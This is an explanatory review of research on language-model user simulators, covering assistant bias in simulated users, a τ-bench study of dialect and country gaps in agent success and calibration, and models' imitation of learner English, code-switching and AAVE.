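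In a travel-planning task, each user had a private list of wishes. When the planner opened by asking how they were, a person answered "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." A base model playing the user gave a similar reply, but an assistant version immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Assistant versions expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this difference arose because the assistant versions tended to copy the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to detect and count.

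The comparison is imperfect because the assistant versions were told to play the user, while the base models simply continued a transcript. There was also an exception in restaurant and hotel booking conversations, where the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B matched the human mix of conversational moves better than its base model did. Simply switching to a base model also has drawbacks, since it can wander off topic or lose track of the user's goal. Kang and colleagues addressed this by having a base model write several candidate messages and an assistant model choose one. The chosen messages were about as close to human text as the base model's own, which suggests that assistant models can recognize a suitable humanlike message even if they don't write one.

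*Flipping the Dialogue* found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model was worse at predicting real users' messages than its assistant version. But base models were the better starting point for further training on user messages. Kang and colleagues formatted their conversations as ordinary transcripts, which may have suited base models better.

*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict people's answers to questions, found that assistant-style training improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where people disagreed. If the same holds for conversations, this training would reduce the accuracy of simulated users most where real users differ most from one another.

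#### A "user direction" inside the model

Other evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, each time once as the user and once as the assistant. They discarded reflections that didn't fit the role and averaged the differences in activations:

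$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\left(h_d^{\text{user}} - h_d^{\text{assistant}}\right)$$

$h_d$ is the activation at the start of a reflection on conversation $d$, and $N$ is the number of conversations. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic largely cancels out, and $v$ is a direction that separates the two roles.

Adding this direction to the model's activations made its messages shorter and more casual. A judge model's rating of how user-like they were rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5, and subtracting the direction lowered it to about 1. The direction was weakly opposed to most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers tested, such as being cooperative and accommodating. In 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations without this intervention, stronger activation along the direction correlated with greater similarity to real students (0.43, or 0.31 after accounting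 for message length). In a separate set of conversations, the activation weakened as the exchange went on, so a simulated user may become more like an assistant the longer it talks.

However, strengthening the direction did not produce a realistic user. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations and asked after each reply whether the user would give up. The strongest intervention raised the share of conversations in which the model predicted an early exit from 48 to 67 percent, but the model identified the right moment in only 4.4 percent either way. In maths tutoring, real students expressed doubt in 34 percent of their messages, while the simulated student did so in 39 percent without the intervention and 57 percent with it.

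These experiments show that, in this model, acting like a user conflicts somewhat with acting like an assistant. They can't show whether assistant training created the conflict, because the researchers did not examine the model before that training. The researchers also worked mainly with one fairly small model.

#### Do stronger models make better users?

*Flipping the Dialogue* concludes that "better assistants yield worse simulators". At simulating users, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant beat a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant on only one. The larger comparison by Zhou and colleagues is more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on their index, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scores of OpenAI's models rose, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to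 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

Stronger models are not reliably better or worse simulators. This is consistent with the idea that assistant training makes models worse at simulating users, but it is only weak evidence for it. Stronger models tend to be better at following complicated instructions, including instructions to play a role, which could offset the harm in some model families. The before-and-after comparisons by Kang and colleagues are better evidence because they come closer to changing only the training.

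The damage also seems to be partly reversible. Gul and colleagues measured how often at least one of three automatic detectors classified a simulated conversation as human. The rate was 10.2 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol, 2.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.6 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then retrained the assistant version of that Llama model on real users' messages and rewarded it for staying on task and fooling a detector that they kept updating. Its rate rose to 71.8 percent. However, a detector trained specifically on the retrained model's conversations still identified them easily, giving them an average 9 percent probability of being real, compared with 96 percent for conversations with people.

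## What happened when people in four countries replaced the simulator?

When Seshadri and colleagues replaced simulated users with people, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of its conversations with SAE speakers and 39.4 percent of those with AAVE speakers. They also found that simulated users predicted the agent's success less accurately with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers. The evidence for the gap in success between the two groups is good, but the evidence on India, Kenya and Nigeria is much weaker. Much of the reported calibration error may also come from how the researchers measured it.

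### How the study worked

Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and user model. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent). In one task that the agent failed all five times, a customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to swap it for the 1,000 ml bottle from another recent order, in a different material if necessary. In one that it completed all five times, a customer wants to switch a desk lamp to the cheapest one available, with the difference going to a gift card.

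The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions, so that neither the people nor the user model would act out a character. Participants read an instruction, typed to the agent in a chat window and clicked a button when they had finished. They had to make every request in the instruction without inventing facts, but otherwise wrote as they normally would. GPT-4o remained the agent throughout, and τ-bench's usual program scored the conversations.

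Each participant did four tasks, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. Participants were in nine groups: SAE and AAVE speakers aged 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over, and people aged 18–34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants, but the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. In total, about 340 people had almost 1,400 conversations.

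Most participants came from Prolific. Prolific had too few people in Nigeria, so the researchers recruited there by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The Nigerian sample may therefore differ from the others in education or experience with AI. The researchers also paid everyone the same amount, which buys more in Nairobi than in Chicago, so participants' motivation may have differed too.

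### Success and calibration by group

Because the study has three tasks at each level from 0 to 100 percent, the average success rate with simulated users is 50 percent by construction. This is the figure to compare with the human rates:

| Group | Success with people | Simulated minus human | ECE | Part from overestimates | Part from underestimates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 | 6 | 6 |
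| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 10.6 | 20.3 | 15 | 5 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.8 | 13.0 | 7 | 6 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 9.0 | 18.9 | 14 | 5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 | 18.9 | 11 | 8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 | 15.6 | 11 | 5 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 | 17.6 | 12 | 6 |

Seshadri and colleagues report the success rates and the ECE, and the other columns are calculated from these. Overestimates and underestimates add up to the ECE, and subtracting underestimates from overestimates gives the average error. For AAVE speakers, overestimates therefore contribute (20.3 + 10.6) / 2, or about 15 points, and underestimates contribute the remaining 5. This assumes roughly equal numbers of conversations at each level, which the method of assigning tasks should produce.

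On average, the simulated rate is almost exactly right for SAE speakers and too high for every other group. Underestimates contribute 5 to 8 points to the ECE in each row, so the groups differ mainly in how much the simulation overestimates success. The ECE doesn't show this difference because it adds overestimates and underestimates together. It is 18.9 for both young AAVE speakers and Indian participants, but a shop that used the simulated average would overestimate success by 9 points for the first group and 4 points for the second.

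Among all American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations, and the ECE was 15.1. The largest errors were on tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8 percent of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs but with only 39.0 percent of people. Across the countries, simulated success rates were closest to human rates at 20 and 40 percent and too high at 80 and 100 percent.

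The dialect gap in success rates was wider among older participants. It was about 8 points among people under 35 (49.2 percent for SAE speakers and 41.0 percent for AAVE speakers), 12 points in the middle group (52.2 and 39.9 percent) and 19 points among people aged 55 or over (52.1 and 33.4 percent).

### What went wrong in the conversations

Seshadri and colleagues sorted the agent's errors into four types. A conversation can contain more than one type, so the columns don't add up to the failure rate. The SAE and AAVE columns cover all ages, and all figures are percentages.

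| Error | Simulated | SAE | AAVE | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2 | 25.2 | 39.0 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Required action missing | 17.8 | 18.5 | 23.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 22.3 |
| Unnecessary action | 5.6 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Information missing or wrong | 31.4 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 23.6 | 21.7 |

The dialect groups differ most in the first row. Errors of this kind, such as an exchange for the wrong item or a refund to the wrong card, were 14 points more common with AAVE speakers. The agent was about equally good at giving both groups the required information. It failed to give that information about twice as often with simulated users as with Americans, so a developer who relied on the simulation might spend time on the wrong problem.

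The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the user alone in 62.2 percent of the human conversations and 40.0 percent of the simulated ones, and the agent alone in 24.5 and 48.9 percent, respectively. People misunderstood the task, left things unclear or made only some of the requests. With so few conversations, each percentage could easily be off by 14 points, so people probably caused more of the failures than simulated users did, but it is hard to tell how many more.

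The figures also depend heavily on what counts as the user model's fault. When Yao and colleagues checked airline conversations by hand, they attributed only 2 to 4 percent of failures to the user model. The tasks were different, but a difference this large suggests that the two teams also applied different standards.

The researchers did not break down the blame by dialect, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The agent may have misread messages in AAVE, or AAVE speakers may have written much as SAE speakers did but differed in something else, such as how they handled the long written instructions. Developers could fix misreading by improving the agent, while a difference in handling instructions might not arise with real customers, who already know what they want.

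The conversations offer few clues. SAE and AAVE speakers wrote 12.6 and 12.4 words per message, used polite expressions in 19.1 and 19.7 percent of messages, and asked questions in 11.6 and 10.0 percent. These measures don't count the grammatical features of AAVE. Simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's, at 13.4 words, but in politeness and questions they differed from both groups much more than the groups differed from each other. They used polite expressions in 39.2 percent of messages and asked questions in 18.8 percent. Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3 percent.

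### Which differences could be chance?

Each person did four tasks, and someone who fails one is more likely to fail another, so the conversations are not independent. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. They also adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI and task difficulty.

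The dialect gap in success is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The coefficient of 0.61 means the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers, enough to raise a 40 percent chance of success to about 55 percent. The raw success rates give an odds ratio of about 1.6, so differences in education or familiarity with AI don't seem to explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain. A rough 95 percent interval for the 11-point gap is 5 to 17 points, allowing only for the number of conversations. A different set of 18 tasks could also have produced a larger or smaller gap.

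The researchers write that the disparity compounds "significantly with age", but their tests show only that the dialect gap is significant among people aged 35–54 (coefficient 0.67, p = 0.01) and among those aged 55 or over (1.24, p = 0.001), not that it is larger in the older group. Judging by the p-values, the difference between the two coefficients is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The oldest AAVE group also has only 22 people. Among participants under 35, the 8-point gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, which would not be convincing on its own.

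None of the differences in success between countries was significant, with all p-values above 0.49. The agent may still have served some countries better than others, because with about 160 conversations per group, the study was about as likely to miss a true 10-point gap as to find it.

Seshadri and colleagues did not test whether the differences in ECE were statistically significant. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between all SAE and all AAVE speakers, and about 5 points for the difference between two groups of 40. The 8.6-point dialect difference is therefore probably real. But ECE is only 5.9 points higher for India than for young SAE speakers, and that difference could well be chance. The paper's abstract names AAVE and Indian English as the varieties that simulated users represent worst, but its data support this only for AAVE.

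### How much of the calibration error is real?

How much chance adds to the ECE depends on the true success rates. If the true rate at a level is $p$ and there are $n$ conversations, the observed rate will miss it on average by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With 27 conversations per level, as in most groups, the difference expected from chance alone is 7.5 points at the 40 and 60 percent levels, 6.1 points at 20 and 80 percent, and zero at 0 and 100 percent, where results cannot vary. The average is 4.6 points, compared with 8 points if the true rate were 50 percent at every level.

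Sorting the tasks by the same five runs that supply the simulated rates adds more. To see how much, suppose that the true success rates of all the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A task that succeeded in $k$ of five runs then has an expected success rate of $(k+1)/7$ in new runs:

| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate in the study | Expected rate in new runs | Apparent error |
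|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 |

If simulated users were perfect substitutes for people, people would succeed at the rates in the third column, and the ECE would still be almost 9 points. Chance variation among the 27 conversations per level would raise it to about 11. The real figure for perfect substitutes is probably somewhat lower, because GPT-4o nearly always passes or nearly always fails many τ-bench tasks, and five runs usually place these correctly. But the reported ECE for young SAE speakers is only 13.0, so the study is weak evidence that simulated users are badly calibrated for them. The 20.3 for AAVE speakers is much harder to explain this way.

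A rerun of the simulation gave direct evidence that the sorting was unstable. When the researchers added an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. The instruction may have caused some of these moves, but chance probably caused many of them.

The errors at individual levels also seem partly real. Unlucky sorting alone would produce about 14 percent success with people on the 0 percent tasks, but success with Americans was 30.8 percent. On the 60 percent tasks, the expected figure was 57 percent and the actual figure was 39.0 percent. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one strange task could cause much of the error. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, notes that the original still has tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome. Such tasks would tend to end up at the 0 percent level, and their results would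 reflect the answer key more than the users.

These problems affect comparisons between groups less, because every group did the same tasks and the researchers compared each with the same simulated rates. Suppose the true simulated rate at the lowest level is 14 percent instead of 0. Correcting it changes the error for both SAE and AAVE speakers by 14 points, so the difference between them stays the same. This holds exactly for signed errors but only approximately for the ECE, which ignores the sign. The gap in success between groups is even more reliable, because calculating it doesn't involve the simulated rates.

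The researchers could have avoided the sorting problem by using five runs to choose the tasks and five new runs to measure the simulated success rate. At the prices Yao and colleagues paid, the 90 extra conversations would have cost about $55.

### A different user model would have given different errors

The close match between simulated users and SAE speakers also depends on using GPT-4o as the user model. Seshadri and colleagues ran all the retail tasks with four user models and the same GPT-4o agent. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation between runs was at most 3.5 points. The first three models are hard to tell apart, but the 9-point difference between the two Claude models is probably not due to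 chance.

If Sonnet 4.5 also added 8 points on the 18 selected tasks, the simulated average would be 58 percent instead of 50, which is too high for every group, including SAE speakers. The researchers can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable simulated customer or saw the tasks during training. Its developers trained it after τ-bench became public, whereas GPT-4o came out a month before the benchmark.

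The choice of user model still matters with newer agents. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired a GPT-5.5 agent with seven user models on 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average score across four domains ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, depending on the user model. In retail alone, it ranged from 58.8 percent with GPT-5.4-mini to 88.6 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each pairing only once per task, but chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference over 114 tasks.

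Jain and Sandhu also had a model check whether the simulated users had followed their instructions. In 24.4 percent of the agent's successful conversations, the user had broken at least one. Abandoning or changing the goal was fairly rare and lowered the agent's success rate by 52 points on average. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, which lowered the rate by only 4 points. In successful conversations, the early information saved the agent about one tool call. The score can therefore be used to detect user models that lose track of their goal, but not ones that do part of the agent's work. These checks don't show whether real customers would have behaved as instructed.

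The user model can change which agent looks better. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, gives scores for four agents with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer. In retail, INTELLECT-3 scored 68.4 percent and GLM-4.5-Air 57.0 percent when Sonnet 4 played the customer. With Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air led by 80.7 to 75.7. Its score had risen by 23.7 points, although neither the agent nor the tasks had changed. Every agent scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain. In telecom, where the agents' scores were mostly further apart, their ranking was the same with all three user models.

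Running an evaluation with several user models shows how much the result depends on which model is used, but only a comparison with people can show which model gives the most accurate result.

### Why the errors went in both directions

Zhou and colleagues found that the agent looked better with most user models than with their 451 American participants. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it elsewhere, which conflicts with the first finding less than it seems to.

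Partly because of its design, Seshadri and colleagues' study finds errors in both directions. A simulated success rate of 0 or 100 percent can be wrong in only one direction, so the simulation must underestimate success on the hardest tasks unless people always fail them. On average, the simulated rate was 4.8 points too high for the American participants and between 3.8 and 6.5 points too high for those in the other countries. Zhou and colleagues found an error in the same direction.

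SAE speakers remain the exception, and the mix of participants doesn't explain why. Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also White and mainly spoke English, so they would presumably resemble the SAE group, for which there was no inflation. But Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent, included airline tasks, and tested many more user models. GPT-4o had one of the lower calibration errors among these models, 9.6 points, not far from the 11.7 for SAE speakers in Seshadri and colleagues' study. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, so they may have tested one of the better-calibrated simulators.

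Simulated scores thus usually seem to be too high when averaged over tasks, but the size of the error depends on the user model and on who the real users are. An evaluator therefore can't correct every score by subtracting the same number of points. A correction that worked for AAVE speakers would make the estimate for SAE speakers about 11 points too low.

### What remains untested

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the dialect or country comparisons with newer models, but there is newer work on calibration in general. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a τ-bench calibration error of 18.8 points for GPT-5.5 as the user model, compared with 6.9 points for a much smaller model trained to simulate users. So newer general-purpose models have not solved the problem, though training may help. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, also found existing simulators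 poorly calibrated, and compared why conversations failed as well as how often they succeeded. But they reused 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, so their τ-bench results concern the same American participants.

The agent's age is a serious limitation. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and a stronger agent might shrink the dialect gap by understanding unusual wording better or asking when something is unclear. The gap could also persist if it came mainly from participants leaving out requests, since an agent can't carry out a request it never receives. Seshadri and colleagues argue that their research questions don't depend on the agent, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether the size of the gaps does.

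All the conversations were in English and about orders at one invented shop. The assigned goals probably led to some mistakes that customers wouldn't make with their own purchases, such as forgetting the second item on a list. Seshadri and colleagues expect differences in communication style to matter more in longer conversations about subjects such as health, but did not test this.

The grouping is also rough, because it relies on self-reported dialect in the United States and doesn't separate native from second-language speakers in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

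That last point matters because fluency can affect the quality of a model's answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave the translations to 34 other models. Each additional point on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The requests were artificial and the conversations only one message long. But if fluency has a similar effect in customer service, the Kenyan average of 43.5 percent could combine good service for fluent speakers with much worse service for others.

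## Can language models imitate non-native speakers and speakers of other languages?

Language models can imitate some of the grammar of non-native English, but there is little evidence that they can imitate how non-native speakers interact with an assistant. When models imitate a dialect or mix two languages, they often use the typical features of that speech far too rarely or far too often. For most of the world's languages, nobody seems to have compared simulated users with real ones.

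### The grammar of learner English

The most favourable evidence comes from *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025). Gao, Wu and colleagues had five models imitate the English of people whose first language is Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai or Urdu, and compared the results with transcripts of real learners. The models played the interviewee. Their instructions described features of the first language, such as Thai politeness particles, and included an example conversation of at least 20 turns in that language with an English translation. A control version left out the first-language information.

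Gao and colleagues compared eight features, including tense agreement, reference words such as "she", and speech acts, meaning moves such as requests and questions. For each feature they defined a distance between the model and the learners:

$$d = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid D, X) - \log p(Y \mid D, X')\right]$$

Here $Y$ is how often the feature occurs, $D$ is the English the speaker has been exposed to, $X$ is the learner's first-language background, and $X'$ is whatever the model draws on in its place. The distance measures how much worse we predict how often a learner will use the feature when we rely on the model's pattern instead of the learners' own, so lower is better.

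These are GPT-4o's distances, averaged over the seven languages:

| Feature | Without first-language information | With it | Languages that improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.44 | 0.13 | 7 of 7 |
| Reference words | 0.54 | 0.25 | 7 of 7 |
| Speech acts | 1.32 | 0.72 | 7 of 7 |
| Tense agreement | 0.15 | 0.07 | 6 of 7 |
| Number agreement | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 of 7 |
| Modal verbs | 0.16 | 0.09 | 6 of 7 |
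| Noun–verb combinations | 0.09 | 0.03 | 6 of 7 |
| Quantifiers and numerals | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 of 7 |

The information helped in 45 of 56 cases, but for words such as "some" and "ten" it made the match worse in every language. Gao and colleagues suggest that models tend to write concise English, which often leaves such words out. But that tendency should affect the output with or without the extra information, so it doesn't explain why the information made the match worse. GPT-4o may have exaggerated a habit it associates with learners. The information improved Qwen2.5-72B's match on this feature for five of the seven languages, so the problem isn't common to all models.

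The study is limited as evidence about simulated users. The learners were answering interview questions, not trying to get something done, such as obtaining a refund. Speech acts also had the largest remaining distance, though distances for different features may not be strictly comparable. A weak match on speech acts matters for simulating customer-service conversations, which consist largely of requests and answers.

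GPT-4o labelled the features automatically, and reviewers who checked a sample judged 84.1 percent of its labels correct. The labels show how often a feature occurs but not whether the speaker used it correctly, so a model could say "many" as often as Thai speakers do and still use it in the wrong places. Because the prompts included whole example conversations, the results don't show how well a short persona prompt such as "you are a customer from Japan" would work.

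Training a model on learners' own writing can produce a closer match than prompting alone. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the writing of 200 learners of English, then trained a separate copy for each of 15 other learners on that person's essays and the teacher's corrections. The copies reproduced each learner's rate and types of error better than GPT-5.4 did when told to play the same person. Yang and colleagues also scored how readily a simulator adopts corrections, but a simulator that always adopts them would score highest, even though real learners sometimes ignore or misunderstand them.

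### Why the right mistakes are not enough

A non-native customer may misunderstand the agent, avoid a difficult phrase, switch languages, give up or accept a wrong answer. Any of these can change the result, but counting tense errors doesn't detect them.

In an invented task in the style of τ-bench, a customer wants to exchange a kettle for the one-litre version, but only if that costs no more. Otherwise, the customer wants to return the kettle. The one-litre version costs $6 more, so the correct result is a return.

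A fluent customer writes, "I'd like to swap my kettle for the one-litre one, unless it costs more. Then I'd rather return it." The agent checks the price, proposes the return, gets the customer's approval and scores 1.

Another customer finds the conditional sentence hard and simplifies it to "I want small kettle, 1 litre. Not pay more." The agent replies that the small kettle costs $6 more and asks whether there is anything else. The customer writes "ok thank you" and keeps a kettle they don't want. The agent scores 0 because the customer never mentioned the return.

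A third customer sends the fluent message using a translation app. This time the agent answers, "It's $6 more. Shall I go ahead and settle the difference with your card?" The customer thinks "settle the difference" means the shop will cover it, and says yes. The agent exchanges the kettle and charges the card. The agent scores 0 again, and the customer has paid for something they had ruled out.

Suppose a simulated user writes, "I want change kettle to one litre, but if it cost more, I return it." The message contains plausible learner errors, but the request is complete, and the user model will probably understand whatever the agent replies. The agent scores 1, as it did with the fluent customer, and the evaluator concludes that it copes well with non-native speakers. The test would also not show the advantage of an agent that asks, "Do you want to pay $6 more, or return the kettle?" That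 agent would probably have succeeded with all three customers.

Nobody seems to have measured how often simulated non-native speakers misunderstand an agent. Research on simulated schoolchildren suggests they would do so too rarely. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examined 3,339 messages from simulated young learners and found that they often showed knowledge or skills beyond those assigned to them. More capable models generally had this problem less, but giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and found the students' language too complex for real learners. A model that shows too much knowledge of fractions when simulating a child may also respond with too much understanding of phrases like "settle the difference" when simulating a non-native speaker.

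A user model that imitates a person's wording more closely doesn't reliably behave more like that person. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave twelve user models examples of the real user's earlier messages. This brought the wording of eleven models closer to the user's, but it didn't consistently improve how the models gave feedback to the assistant.

### Switching between languages

Many people use two languages in one conversation, which linguists call code-switching. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) recorded 39 Korean students practising spoken English with an AI partner over six weeks. The students used Korean in 7.2 percent of their utterances. The rate was 12.0 percent when the partner said it understood Korean and 3.4 percent when it acted as though it understood only English. Most switches were a word or two inside an English sentence, often the name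 of a dish or a holiday.

When GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the students, they switched languages in 76.4 and 73.3 percent of utterances, about ten times as often as real students. Park and colleagues then gave the models a list of the reasons why real students switch, with examples. The models' reasons became somewhat more realistic, but they still switched in 69.6 and 75.1 percent of utterances. A developer who tested a tutor on these simulated students would prepare it for far more Korean than real students use.

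The simulated students also never switched languages to correct their partner, which accounted for 2.8 percent of the real students' switches. In one real conversation, a student said that Koreans eat cold noodles with *gyeoja*, or mustard, and the partner asked whether they meant *gyoja*, or dumplings. The student said no and explained. The simulations may lack such corrections partly because the same model played both sides, which left less room for misunderstanding, whereas the real students spoke to a system that could mishear them. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the reasons for the simulated switches, and it had been right only 72.3 percent of the time on real ones. But labelling errors can't explain the tenfold difference in how often the models switched.

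Models do better when they only have to write a plausible sentence that mixes languages. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which generated text largely followed natural patterns of switching, except that it tended to repeat a word in both languages. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) found that additional training on natural English–Spanish sentences helped models write fluent mixed text more consistently. It also found that traditional automatic scores didn't correlate with human judgments, so evaluators can't rely on them to check a bilingual simulator. Neither result shows that models switch languages when a real person would.

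### Imitating AAVE

Three studies of generated African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) draw on the same public collection of interviews with Black Americans but seem to disagree about how good the imitations are. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) told three small models that they were an African American man or woman from a particular city, telling their life story in an interview. Real speakers used negative concord, as in "I don't never have no problems", in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences. Llama 3 used it in 231, Gemma 2 in 188 and GPT-4o-mini in 23. For "ain't", the rate was 85 for people, 254 for Gemma 2 and less than 1 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the models err in different directions, an evaluator couldn't apply the same correction to all of them.

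Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews from each model and often found stereotypes such as absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape. A simulated customer might mention similar details while asking for a refund. The agent could then react to a background that the real customer doesn't have or wouldn't mention.

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models five turns of a real conversation and a summary of what the next speaker would say, then asked for the next turn without naming a dialect. At least one of five AAVE features appeared in 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns, compared with 14 percent of people's. The human sample had only 100 turns, so the true rate for people could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent, but even the low end is above the models' rates.

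Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 228 Black Americans to rate real and generated text without knowing which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, the raters gave real interview answers 0.39 for sounding like something a Black American would say, and generated answers 0.85 to 1.01. They didn't find most generated text mocking, but they gave Llama 3's imitations of tweets 0.14 for sounding mocking, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

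The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Sandoval and colleagues asked for AAVE by name and gave the models two to five real examples and the beginning of the text to continue. Their raters also judged whether the text was convincing, which it can be without using each feature at the right rate. The raters scored real interview answers 0.18 for containing AAVE features and GPT-4o-mini's answers 1.18. This suggests that the model exaggerated the dialect, which would be a fault in a simulated user even if no reader objected.

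Interviews may be the wrong standard for simulating customers who write to a shop's chatbot. De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which a Black interviewer knew the speaker well, because people may shift towards standard English with strangers. They may do the same with a chatbot. Seshadri and colleagues didn't count AAVE features in their participants' messages to the shop, so nobody knows how much AAVE a realistic simulated customer should use. A simulated customer that uses a lot of it could be less accurate than one that uses none.

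Generated dialect could also make an agent look more capable than it is. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered reasoning questions converted into African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Performance fell much less when rules inserted AAVE features into the questions than when people rewrote them. Language models may write better AAVE than such rules do, but an evaluator would have to compare their writing with that of people to find out.

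### Chat logs in English, Chinese and Russian

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison across languages. The researchers gave models the first message of a real chatbot conversation and the chatbot's reply, and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. They tested nine models on 2,000 English conversations, using 46 prompts, and measured how strongly the simulated and real messages correlated in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

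The correlations were low partly because the task is hard. Twelve people who tried to write the user's next message did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, though they did better on grammar and on predicting when the user would stop. The models continued the conversation 87 to 99 percent of the time and predicted its end less accurately than a coin toss.

With 10,000 conversations in each language, three of the models did about as poorly in Chinese and Russian as in English. They matched vocabulary better in Chinese, and grammar and style better in English. Results also varied more between models in Chinese and Russian, where the smallest model often did worst. A user model that works in English may therefore not work as well in another language.

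Ivey and colleagues also tested whether the simulation is more accurate for people who already write like a model. In 100,000 English conversations, it was more accurate when the user's first message was longer, more polite and less toxic, and had fewer typos. This would be expected if a user model writes in much the same way whoever it imitates. The result also suggests that simulated users are least accurate for people who write short messages with many mistakes, including some non-native speakers. But the researchers didn't know the users' first languages, so the point about non-native speakers is inferred from writing style.

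Newer simulators have partly reduced these errors. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) adapted Ivey and colleagues' measures and found that a model trained on real users' messages matched their typos, message length and endings more closely than models told to play a user. But a simulator trained this way learns what the users in its training data are like, so it could remain just as inaccurate for groups who are rare in those data.

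### Scarce data and missing tests

Data on these speakers are scarce. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research showing that AAVE is rare in the text used to train models, and that the AAVE that does appear tends to be performance rather than ordinary conversation. Yang and colleagues first had to train on many learners together because half the learners in the essay collection they used had written three essays or fewer. Few collections of code-switched text exist, and almost all involve English.

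Scarce training data can't be the whole explanation, though. English has by far the most training data, but Ivey and colleagues found simulated users inaccurate in English too. In the study by De Timmerman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on recognised AAVE best but produced the least of it, so it evidently had enough data to identify the dialect. Its later training may have discouraged it from producing AAVE, since De Timmerman and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in such training score standard English higher. Adding more text in a dialect might therefore help less than developers hope unless they also change what they reward.

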